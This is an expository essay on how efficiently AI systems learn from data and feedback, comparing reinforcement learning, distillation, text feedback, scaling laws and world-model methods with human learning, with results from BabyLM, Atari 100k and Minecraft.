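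Worked examples seem to work better when a model doesn't know how to do a task, and pass-or-fail feedback when it knows how but does it unreliably. Nobody has yet turned this into a general rule. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of that field, lists it as an open question when a model needs richer feedback than pass or fail.

Another reply to Ord is that one verdict adjusts thousands of decisions at once. Suppose that a model checks its units in half of its attempts, and passes 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. The average reward is 0.5, so a pass has an advantage of +0.5 and a fail −0.5, and the attempts with a check have an average advantage of +0.1. A single attempt is too random to reveal this benefit, but over 10,000 attempts with a check, the random error in the average shrinks to about 0.005 and the benefit is obvious. The same verdicts also reveal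 the effect of every other habit that varies between attempts, while the advantage of habits that make no difference averages out to about zero. In total, the model can't learn more than one bit per verdict, but a habit such as checking units may help with every later problem that involves them.

Ord himself thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. Google DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Because rewards carry few bits of information, Ord expected models to improve much more on the subjects their developers had chosen than on anything else.

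Some results from Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues' *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) fit this prediction. When they trained a small Qwen model on chemistry questions with GRPO, its chemistry score rose from 41% to 69%, but its scores in biology, physics, materials science and software tool use rose by an average of only 1.6 points. They did not test a large model or a broad mixture of tasks, either of which might spread the benefits further.

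### Whether this explains how reinforcement learning scales

In a later essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord compared two curves that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computing to answer each question raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer. Ord wrote that such poor returns fitted the "extreme information inefficiency" of reinforcement learning.

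A commenter named Jacob pointed out a problem with this explanation. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic scale would be further to the right but just as steep. The curve would be flatter only if reinforcement learning lost efficiency faster than pretraining as training went on. Jacob thought this could result from longer attempts or from overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training problems.

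Ord agreed that his explanation was not "quite the right shape" and tried to work out how much longer attempts could account for. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, attempts had grown from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in a straight line. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of steps so far, the total computing grows with the square of the number of steps:

computing ∝ steps², so log(steps) = ½ log(computing)

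A developer who spends 100 times as much then gets only ten times as many steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in spending adds half as much ability as it would if attempts stayed the same length.

This explains part of the effect Ord described. He estimated that a developer would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining. Jacob's guess amounted to 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and he expected the gap to narrow as developers bought better training problems.

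The measurements are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and that Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. It also cites a much smaller experiment in which a better algorithm produced a curve more than twice as steep as GRPO's. The slope therefore depends partly on the algorithm, but the limit of one bit per verdict applies whichever algorithm is used.

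### Getting more than a verdict

This limit assumes that the reward is a pass or a fail. A partial score can carry more information. Ord calculates that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Developers can also grade each step of an attempt. Ten pass-or-fail grades on a ten-step solution carry up to ten bits and show where the attempt went wrong.

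Grading a model's reasoning steps is difficult. Adhinarta and colleagues note that developers usually have to train another model to do it. Finding the faulty step in an argument can itself take a good deal of reasoning, according to work that *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reviews. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model trains first on feedback about its reasoning steps and then on verdicts about its final answers.

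*Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), a set of flashcards on a tutorial by the AI researcher Eric Jang, describes 100 imagined games of the board game Go between equal players, each about 300 moves long. If a better move decided one game and chance decided the rest, a program that learned to copy the winners would have one useful example among some 30,000 moves. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, avoided this problem by searching ahead from each position and training its network to imitate the preferences the search produced.

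A position in Go has up to 361 legal moves, so specifying one move can provide up to 8.5 bits of information, and specifying every move in a 300-move game can provide up to about 2,500. The program gets these bits from its own computation, not from the result of the game. Language models can't easily copy this method, because a partly finished argument can continue in a practically unlimited number of ways and is harder to judge than a board position.

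### Learning from a teacher

A language model can get feedback on every token if a better model is available to act as its teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher then grades each token in it. The grade is roughly

log₂(teacher's probability for the token) − log₂(student's probability for it)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the grade is −3.3 and training makes the token less likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won. The older form of distillation, in which the student studies the teacher's attempts, is like watching a grandmaster reach positions that a beginner never gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach comment on each of the beginner's own moves.

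In the company's example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of thought. It didn't penalise the wrong answer at the end, because that followed from what came before.

To measure the benefit of denser feedback, Thinking Machines Lab first trained a Qwen model on mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards for 70 steps. It then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached its teacher's level in under ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less computing. The Qwen team had found a similar advantage. Reinforcement learning raised one of its models to 67.6% on the AIME using 17,920 hours of chip time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours.

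Here, learning from another model's outputs was several times faster than learning the same skill from rewards, although it is certainly slower than copying weights, and Hinton called it slow and painful. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, and that a strategy, like a scientific discovery, is much easier to teach than to find. The method does little for the most advanced model in a field because that model has no better one to learn from.

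### Learning from written feedback

A model may still be able to teach itself if it gets more information after an attempt than it had before. When a program crashes, the computer usually reports an error such as "division by zero" and the line number, which is much more informative than just "fail". *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which the model makes an attempt, reads criticism of it and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the improved version on the first try.

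Hübotter and colleagues use the feedback without a second attempt. Their method, SDPO, shows the model its own attempt together with the error message and recomputes the probability of each token in that attempt. In one example, a model had to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that it should leave out n. After seeing this, the model gave a much lower probability to the part of its code that included n, while the other probabilities hardly changed. Training then adjusts the model so that its probabilities without the feedback move closer to those it gave with the feedback. This turns what the model learned in context into a change to its weights. Copies of a digital mind would also need to do this to pool what they learn in context.

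In the first tests, on a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. It could also learn from problems the model had never solved, which pass-or-fail training cannot do. On very hard problems, it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

Adhinarta and colleagues then found that Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same programming problems, holding back only some of the test cases. They repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside for the final test. On these new problems, GRPO raised three models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. SDPO learned faster at first on its training problems, but what it learned didn't carry over to the new ones. In chemistry it reached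 78%, compared with GRPO's 69%, but its average score in the other subjects fell by 16.6 points.

Showing the model a correct solution instead of an error message often doesn't make it a better teacher. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) compared teachers that could see a worked solution with teachers that saw only the problem. The teachers without the solution often did as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length and the student had to answer without doing so, which suggests that students were learning the teacher's way of reasoning and not the content of the solution. Adhinarta and colleagues found the same, and in their work the solution hardly changed the teacher's grades.

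Extra information can even do harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, reports relative drops of up to 17% in the scores of some reasoning models. According to the review, error messages are safer than full solutions because a student can memorise the answer more easily when a hint gives more of it away. But an error message helps only a model that can interpret it, and *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that SDPO relies on the model's existing ability. The message about division by zero contains enough information to repair one program, but researchers have not yet found a dependable way to make a model learn from it to check for zero in the next one.

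## How large the gap with people is, and what explains it

A person who is told only "pass" or "fail" also gets at most one bit per attempt, so how little a verdict teaches can't fully explain why people seem to learn faster than machines. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, and argued that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. His counts of data are roughly right, but the ratios measure more than efficiency, because people and models start with different knowledge and end up with different abilities.

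### The counts

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million. Developers train the most advanced models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, but it is only 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and reaches a millionfold only at 200 trillion. Meta's Llama 4 Scout trained on about 40 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as much text as a person takes in by age 18.

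Patel's second comparison is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. He says that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as practice, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its driving software, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Tesla's total is 400 million hours and Waymo's is 8 million. Tesla's total is about 4,000 times the teenager's waking hours, which is within Patel's range, but Waymo's is only about 90 times, unless one adds the billions of miles it has simulated. Mileage is also only a rough measure of training data, because a car can drive many miles without its software learning anything.

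Yarrow Bouchard makes a similar comparison in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), using AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or 23 years of play in total, and says AlphaStar played 60,000 years of games against itself. DeepMind's published training details imply only about 13,300 years.

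| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million words | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1 million |
| Driving, lessons only | 20 hours | 8 to 400 million hours | 400,000 to 20 million |
| Driving, with 16 years of life | 93,000 hours | 8 to 400 million hours | 90 to 4,000 |
| StarCraft II | 23 years | 13,300 to 60,000 years | 580 to 2,600 |

Patel's other example is the robot arm. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar one by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one. The arms are good enough, since a human operator can do useful work with them. But the operator already knows how to pick up a cup and only has to learn how the controls move the arm, while the AI system has to learn both.

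The language ratio is also an unfair measure of sample efficiency because the person and the model don't reach the same level of performance. Someone who has heard or read 200 million words doesn't know the tax law of 50 countries. Hinton guessed that GPT-4 knew a thousand times as much as a person. If the data a learner needs grew in proportion to what it ends up knowing, that difference alone would reduce the ratio to between 50 and 1,000. Testing people on next-word prediction, the task models train for, wouldn't settle the matter either, because language models have been better at it than people since at least 2022.

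### What people know before they start

Hinton's explanation for fast human learning was that people start with a rich prior. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much that prior helps. Volunteers took about two minutes to finish a simple game with ladders, monsters and a key. The researchers then changed how the game looked but left the underlying problem the same. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In another, a busy background hid which surfaces a player could stand on. In a third, the whole game was turned on its side, so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way.

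Each change slowed people down. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, players needed more than 20 minutes. They moved almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising the moves that worked. Most of the changes hardly affected a reinforcement learning program, because it had no prior knowledge of objects, such as what a ladder is for.

Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at this game. The full effect was probably larger, because even in the hardest version people still knew that objects persist and that actions have effects. Prior knowledge also accounts for a large part of the StarCraft ratio, and of the gap between an adult and a program that starts with nearly random weights in any other comparison.

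But prior knowledge explains less of the gap for language models, which also have rich priors after pretraining. How people got their priors also matters. If a child needs less experience than a model to acquire a useful prior, the child is still the more efficient learner. A fair test for driving would give a general learning program 16 years' worth of videos, books and simulated worlds, followed by 20 hours in a car. Nobody has taught a program to drive that way, although it would be much simpler than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

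### What people see and touch

Much of a child's experience has nothing to do with words. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second. The two eyes see almost the same scene, so together they provide perhaps 12 million bits of distinct information per second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds in the first 12 years:

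12 million × 200 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Forty trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits each, contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a twelve-year-old has received 15 times as much data as the model.

Patel himself estimates that everything a person senses before adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, that is roughly a thousandth of the retinal figure or less. The estimates differ so much because each moment of vision is very similar to the next. A child who stares at a wall for a minute gets 720 million bits from the retina and learns almost nothing. Nobody knows how many bits would be left without the repetition.

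Patel replies that people who are blind, deaf, or both are just as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that need a missing sense. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, although he seems not to count signed words.

This is strong evidence that the number of visual bits doesn't matter much, but it doesn't show that text alone would do as well. If vision provides 99% of the brain's sensory input, a blind child would still get about 24 trillion bits from the other senses by age 12, a seventh of what the text contains. Many of those bits are also especially useful because they come from the child's own experiments. A child who wonders whether a cup will tip over can push it, whereas a model in pretraining can learn the answer only if a passage happens to mention it.

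### What evolution supplied

Some people object that a newborn has the benefit of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which they compare to pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, because it has about three billion base pairs and two bits are enough to specify each, which makes 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so there is one bit of genome for every 17,000 synapses, which is too little for evolution to have set the strength of each one separately.

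Evolution could still have supplied a very good way to learn. Patel suggests that it found the settings of the learning process and the goals that guide it. Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, thinks the goals mattered more. A baby that is innately curious and pays attention to faces will seek out informative experiences, and the instructions for these traits might fit into a small part of a genome.

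If Patel is right, the gap is real, and it exists because evolution gave the brain a better learning procedure. Developers who want an equally good one would have to find it themselves.

### What a bigger brain is worth

Large models need less data than small ones to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any model. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. Nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to one weight, but researchers have measured how much adding weights helps.

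In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with a formula that researchers call the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained according to its findings:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having too little data. The researchers chose the constants A, B, a and b to fit their measurements.

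The amount of computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer can therefore add 1% to N, take 1% off D and spend about the same. This lowers A/Nᵃ by about a% of its value and raises B/Dᵇ by about b% of its value. If the developer has already found the best split, the two changes must cancel out:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The loss from limited size is then b/a times the loss from limited data, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. Now suppose that the model gets unlimited weights. The loss from limited size disappears, so the developer can reduce the data from D to D′ until the loss from limited data is as large as both were before:

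B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original constants, this factor is 8.5, which Patel rounds to about 10. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants give a factor of 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the original advice on how to balance model size and data.

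The formula may also fail for something as lopsided as a brain, which has a vast number of connections and little data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula's errors are largest where size and data are most unbalanced. They proposed a more accurate version that raises A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ to a power. This change doesn't affect the best split or the derivation above, so the same expression applies with their constants.

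| Constants | a | b | Reduction in data with unlimited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected Chinchilla | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Newer formula, 404 earlier training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Newer formula, 134 new training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The brain's advantage would be smaller still, because 100 trillion is only 20 times 5 trillion. With either set of Chinchilla constants, a model 20 times larger needs between a fifth and a quarter as much data. Patel concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions of times, and that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

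He assumes that the developer has found the best split of compute between weights and data, which is about 20 tokens per weight, as in a model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers often train small models on about 2,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model loses far more from its limited size than from limited data. With the corrected constants, unlimited weights would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 160.

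Size may therefore explain much more of the gap in driving. The computer in many Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion 4-bit weights, or about one for every 3,000 synapses in the driver's brain. If driving follows a similar law, a network that small needs far more data than a large one, and it may never drive as well no matter how much data it gets.

### Adding one skill

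Patel's strongest point is about models that have finished pretraining. He writes that an educated person doesn't need "100 different professors" to learn a new programming language, but a model does. For each skill they want to add, AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. Patel found job advertisements for lawyers to draft realistic company filings and for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. During reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The head start people get from evolution and childhood can't explain this gap, because the model already has its general education.

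Companies may buy more examples than a model needs, though. Patel himself notes that a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so it pays to buy far more examples than a single student would use. Hundreds of lawyers also cover more of the law than one student would learn. Sagtani and Garg's model learned to diagnose faults from 1,200 worked examples. A trainee engineer would probably need far fewer, but nobody gave trainees the same task.

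In a more direct measurement, Kim and colleagues continued the pretraining of an existing model on mathematical web pages. The usual method used 73 billion tokens, while theirs did better with 4 billion. But 4 billion tokens is still 20 times as many words as a person encounters before adulthood, and the model needed them to improve at a single subject.

Hinton would reply that the fair comparison is with in-context learning. A model that has the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool in its context may need no more examples than a person who has read it. But the model has to read the manual again in the next session, whereas the person remembers at least some of it. Patel is considering what it takes to learn a skill permanently and Hinton what it takes to learn it for one session, so they can both be right.

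### Training on as much text as a person gets

Researchers can avoid many of these complications by giving a model about as much text as a person gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits its main entrants to 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has heard or read by age 13. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third round.

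The models did best at grammar. One test presents pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability. Some entrants did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on vastly more text. A machine can therefore learn most of the grammar this test covers from about as many words as a child gets. The entrants still did worse than people on a set of comprehension tasks. A paper at the accompanying workshop also found that models trained on 100 million words were far behind children at detecting when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as the rule that an answer should be relevant.

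Models of this size also failed to develop reliable in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the internal mechanisms it requires appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, 12 to 25 times the 200 million words a person encounters before adulthood. Hinton may be right that a pretrained model picks up new tasks as quickly as a person, but training such a model with standard methods takes far more language than a person ever hears.

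The 2025 challenge added a track for learning from interaction, in which a model wrote text and a larger model corrected or scored it. In the winning entry, the smaller model completed stories and the larger one scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Models in this track generally did worse than models that only read their 100 million words. Only four teams took part, but the result fits Huszár's view that current methods get little out of an interaction, even when the teacher is patient and fluent.

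Progress from one year to the next has been modest. In the main track, no 2025 entry beat the previous year's winner on the average of all the tests. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading entry in the 2026 track for models trained on 10 million words. An autonomous AI research system did most of the work on that entry. On 8 September its average score was 42.25, which was 0.45 points ahead of the best outside entry. Given a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, the leading models preferred the grammatical one about 70% of the time. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored between 36 and 41, when guessing would give 37.5. But 10 million words is only what a child hears in the first year or two, and a two-year-old would fail most of these tests as well.

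BabyLM also limits how often a model may reread its text. Without that limit, a developer can use extra computing to make up for missing data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work which found that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as the same amount of new text, but that the benefit of further passes falls off quickly.

Kim and colleagues tested how much more a developer could get from 200 million tokens, the number Patel estimated for a person. With standard methods, models that were too large or reread the text too often began to memorise it and got worse at predicting other text. The researchers prevented this with a penalty on large weights that was up to 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helped because each model had learned different patterns. From the trend in their results,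 they estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this method, even with unlimited computing power.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a model during training, trained each new version partly on the predictions of the one before, and combined the most useful ones. After 960 passes over the text, the combined model predicted new text as well as an ordinary model would with 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of science and common-sense questions, the advantage was 16-fold. Even so, the combined model answered only 49% of the easy school science questions correctly.

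These results qualify Patel's remark that training may not have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. Researchers have found methods that are five to thirteen times more sample-efficient, but they take a great deal of computing, and developers had little reason to use them while new text was plentiful. They also differ greatly from how children learn, since they can involve training on the same text 960 times.

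### How much remains unexplained

If the 13-fold gain from better methods also held for the largest models, the language ratio would fall from 50,000–1,000,000 to about 4,000–80,000. Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that their own gains would persist with more data, but nobody has tested this on trillions of tokens. One shouldn't divide the lower ratio again by the factor of seven or eight for unlimited weights, because these methods already use models that are very large for the amount of text.

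The size of the remaining gap depends mostly on how much more a model learns than a person does. If Hinton's guess of a thousand times is about right, and data needs grow in proportion, the remaining gap is a factor of 4 to 80. If a model learns only ten times as much, the factor is still in the hundreds or thousands. The evidence about in-context learning points towards the lower range, since models need 12 to 25 times as many words as a person to acquire that ability. A reasonable guess is that, after accounting for size and better training methods, people learn from language ten to a hundred times more efficiently than models do. People's experience of the physical world probably explains some of this difference, and a better learning procedure probably explains the rest.

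A gap of that size would weaken Hinton's argument much less than a millionfold gap would. If it also applied to interactions, each copy would learn between a hundredth and a tenth of what a person does, and 10,000 copies with different experiences could together learn as much as 100 to 1,000 people. But these figures come from pretraining on text, and the poor results of BabyLM's interaction track suggest that models may do worse when learning from conversation.

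No one knows how large the gap is for lasting new skills. An experimenter could measure it by teaching the same invented programming language to a group of programmers and to a pretrained model, counting the examples each needed, and testing them all a week later without the manual.

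## Getting more from each interaction by computing more

Researchers made language models five to thirteen times more sample-efficient by using more computation on the same text. Some reinforcement learning programs also use extra computation to learn more from limited experience, by building a simulator from that experience and practising inside it. Such programs have learned many video games from two hours of play per game, about as much practice as their human competitors had.

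### Practising in a learned simulator

When developers train a language model with pass-or-fail rewards, they typically use each attempt once or a few times and then discard it. Model-based reinforcement learning instead keeps the attempts and uses them to train a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of the system's actions. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most successful programs of this kind.

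The program starts by playing a game badly and recording every screen, action and reward. One neural network compresses each screen into a short list of numbers that describes the state of the game. The world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward, and training corrects it wherever its predictions differ from the recording. Two more networks learn to suggest promising moves and estimate how much reward will follow from a given state.

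Before each real move, the program searches by picking several possible moves, imagining what would follow from each, and spending more of its imagined steps on the moves that look best. It then plays the move that did best in the search and trains the move-suggesting network to prefer it. The program can therefore learn about several moves it never tried while making only one real move. In simulated robot-control tasks, the search needs 32 imagined states per decision, while a rival program needs 9,216 for similar results.

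The program also goes back over its old records. Suppose that in the first ten minutes it reached a good position and then wasted it. The recorded rewards make the position look worthless. An hour later, with a better world model and more skill, the program can search again from the same position and replace the old estimate:

value = average over N imagined continuations of (predicted rewards along the way + estimated value of the final state)

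Later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. The old record now teaches something it couldn't teach when it was new.

If the world model is wrong, the new estimate will be wrong too. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. The limit shrinks to zero as the model and its value estimates become perfect, but it may be large early in training. Their program therefore relies on recorded rewards at first, and keeps using them for its newest records. Errors also build up over long sequences. If each imagined step had a 99% chance of being right, 15 steps would all be right 86% of the time, but 1,000 steps almost never would.

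### Two hours of Atari

The usual test is Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or just under two hours of play. Researchers convert each result to a scale on which random play scores 0 and an average human player scores 1:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (person − random play)

In 2021, EfficientZero became the first program to beat the human score on both the mean and the median after two hours of Atari play. An older program, DQN, had reached a similar mean with 500 times as much play, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). EfficientZero V2 raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29, where 1 is the human score. It started with no knowledge of ladders, keys or monsters, so these results are strong evidence that a digital mind can learn a lot from each interaction.

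The mean makes the program look better overall than it was, though, because about half of it comes from three games. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games and did very badly in some of the others.

| Game | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
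| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Knoche points out that the program does best in games that require quick reactions and give frequent rewards. It struggles when rewards are rare, as in Private Eye, when it has to explore a maze, as in Ms. Pac-Man, or when it has to time its moves patiently, as in Freeway. In nine of the games, people beat every program that Wang and colleagues listed.

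The game Freeway shows why more computing doesn't always help. The player has to cross a busy road and gets a reward only on reaching the other side. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that a program moving at random will almost certainly never get across within its allowance of play. Its records then contain no rewards, so the world model predicts none, and the search can't rank one move above another, however many games it imagines.

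Once a program gets across, it can learn the game quickly. DIAMOND, for example, scored 33, more than the average person. The program in *NASDAQ* (2026) averaged 13 over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 25, which suggests that in some runs it got across by chance and in others it never did. Developers can make a first crossing more likely by rewarding a program for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57, an earlier DeepMind program, used such rewards to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a larger Atari collection, but it played for far longer than two hours.

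EfficientZero V2's record has lasted well. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named it the best program. DyMoDreamer, published that September, scored lower, with a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71.

In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox tested how much extra computing could do without a world model. They started from BBF, a 2023 program that trains on its records many times to get more out of them. BBF does best with eight weight updates per action, whereas DQN made one update for every four actions. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates, which took about eight times as much computing and raised the average over the middle half of the results from 0.84 to 0.96. EfficientZero V2's published scores give roughly 1.3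 on the same measure.

A single network about as large as the five combined used 14 times as much computing as the original, but the score fell to 0.72, probably because the network fit its few records too closely. Extra computing therefore helps only with a method that prevents this.

Atari 100k also leaves out the games that most need exploration or memory. In October 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* reported results on ten games chosen for their difficulty. The programs trained on 200 million frames of each game, more than 900 hours of play and 500 times the Atari 100k allowance.

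### Minecraft from recordings

A program can learn to reach rare rewards by watching people who already know where to find them, instead of discovering them by itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this approach in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* to train a program called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools, and dig for the diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

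An earlier version, DreamerV3, had learned to find diamonds without human examples, but it needed up to 100 million steps of live play, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Dreamer 4 learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recordings, more than a year of full-time play by paid contractors. It first learned to predict the video, given the players' actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its own world model, where reinforcement learning could improve on what the players had done.

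The researchers tested it in 1,000 new Minecraft worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. OpenAI's earlier program VPT, which learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of video, rarely got further than making sticks. A version of Google's Gemma 3 model that imitated the contractors made an iron pickaxe in 11% of worlds. Practice in the world model helped most with the hardest steps.

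Hafner and colleagues tested the world model itself by having a person play inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier simulator. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. A simulator with these limits is poorly suited to practising a plan that takes 20 minutes.

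Dreamer 4 needed surprisingly few recorded actions. In a separate test, the researchers gave the world model all the video but the keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of how well it predicted the effects of actions, it reached 85% and 100% of the accuracy of a model given all the actions. This supports Hinton's hope that models can learn a great deal from video. A robot might learn how objects behave from ordinary films and need its own experience mainly to learn what its motors do.

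### More from the same text

The simplest way to make up for limited text with more computing is to train on the same text repeatedly, but the benefit fades after about four passes, and after about 40, more passes add little. Averaging the predictions of several models, as Kim and colleagues did, works better. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that ten models with 1.8 billion weights each, trained on 100 million tokens, together did as well as an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. That is 180 weights for every token, whereas the Chinchilla law recommends about one weight for every 20 tokens. Users don't have to keep running all the models. Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

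Developers can also have a model write new text based on the old. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia, which produced about 18 times as much synthetic text as real text. A model trained on both did as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text, and further rewriting seemed unlikely to help much. They did better by having Llama insert passages of reasoning that explained how each part of a document led to the next. This was worth 1.8 times as much real text, even though Llama wrote less. But Llama had itself learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so some of the benefit may have come from that data, though the researchers argue that this doesn't explain all of it.

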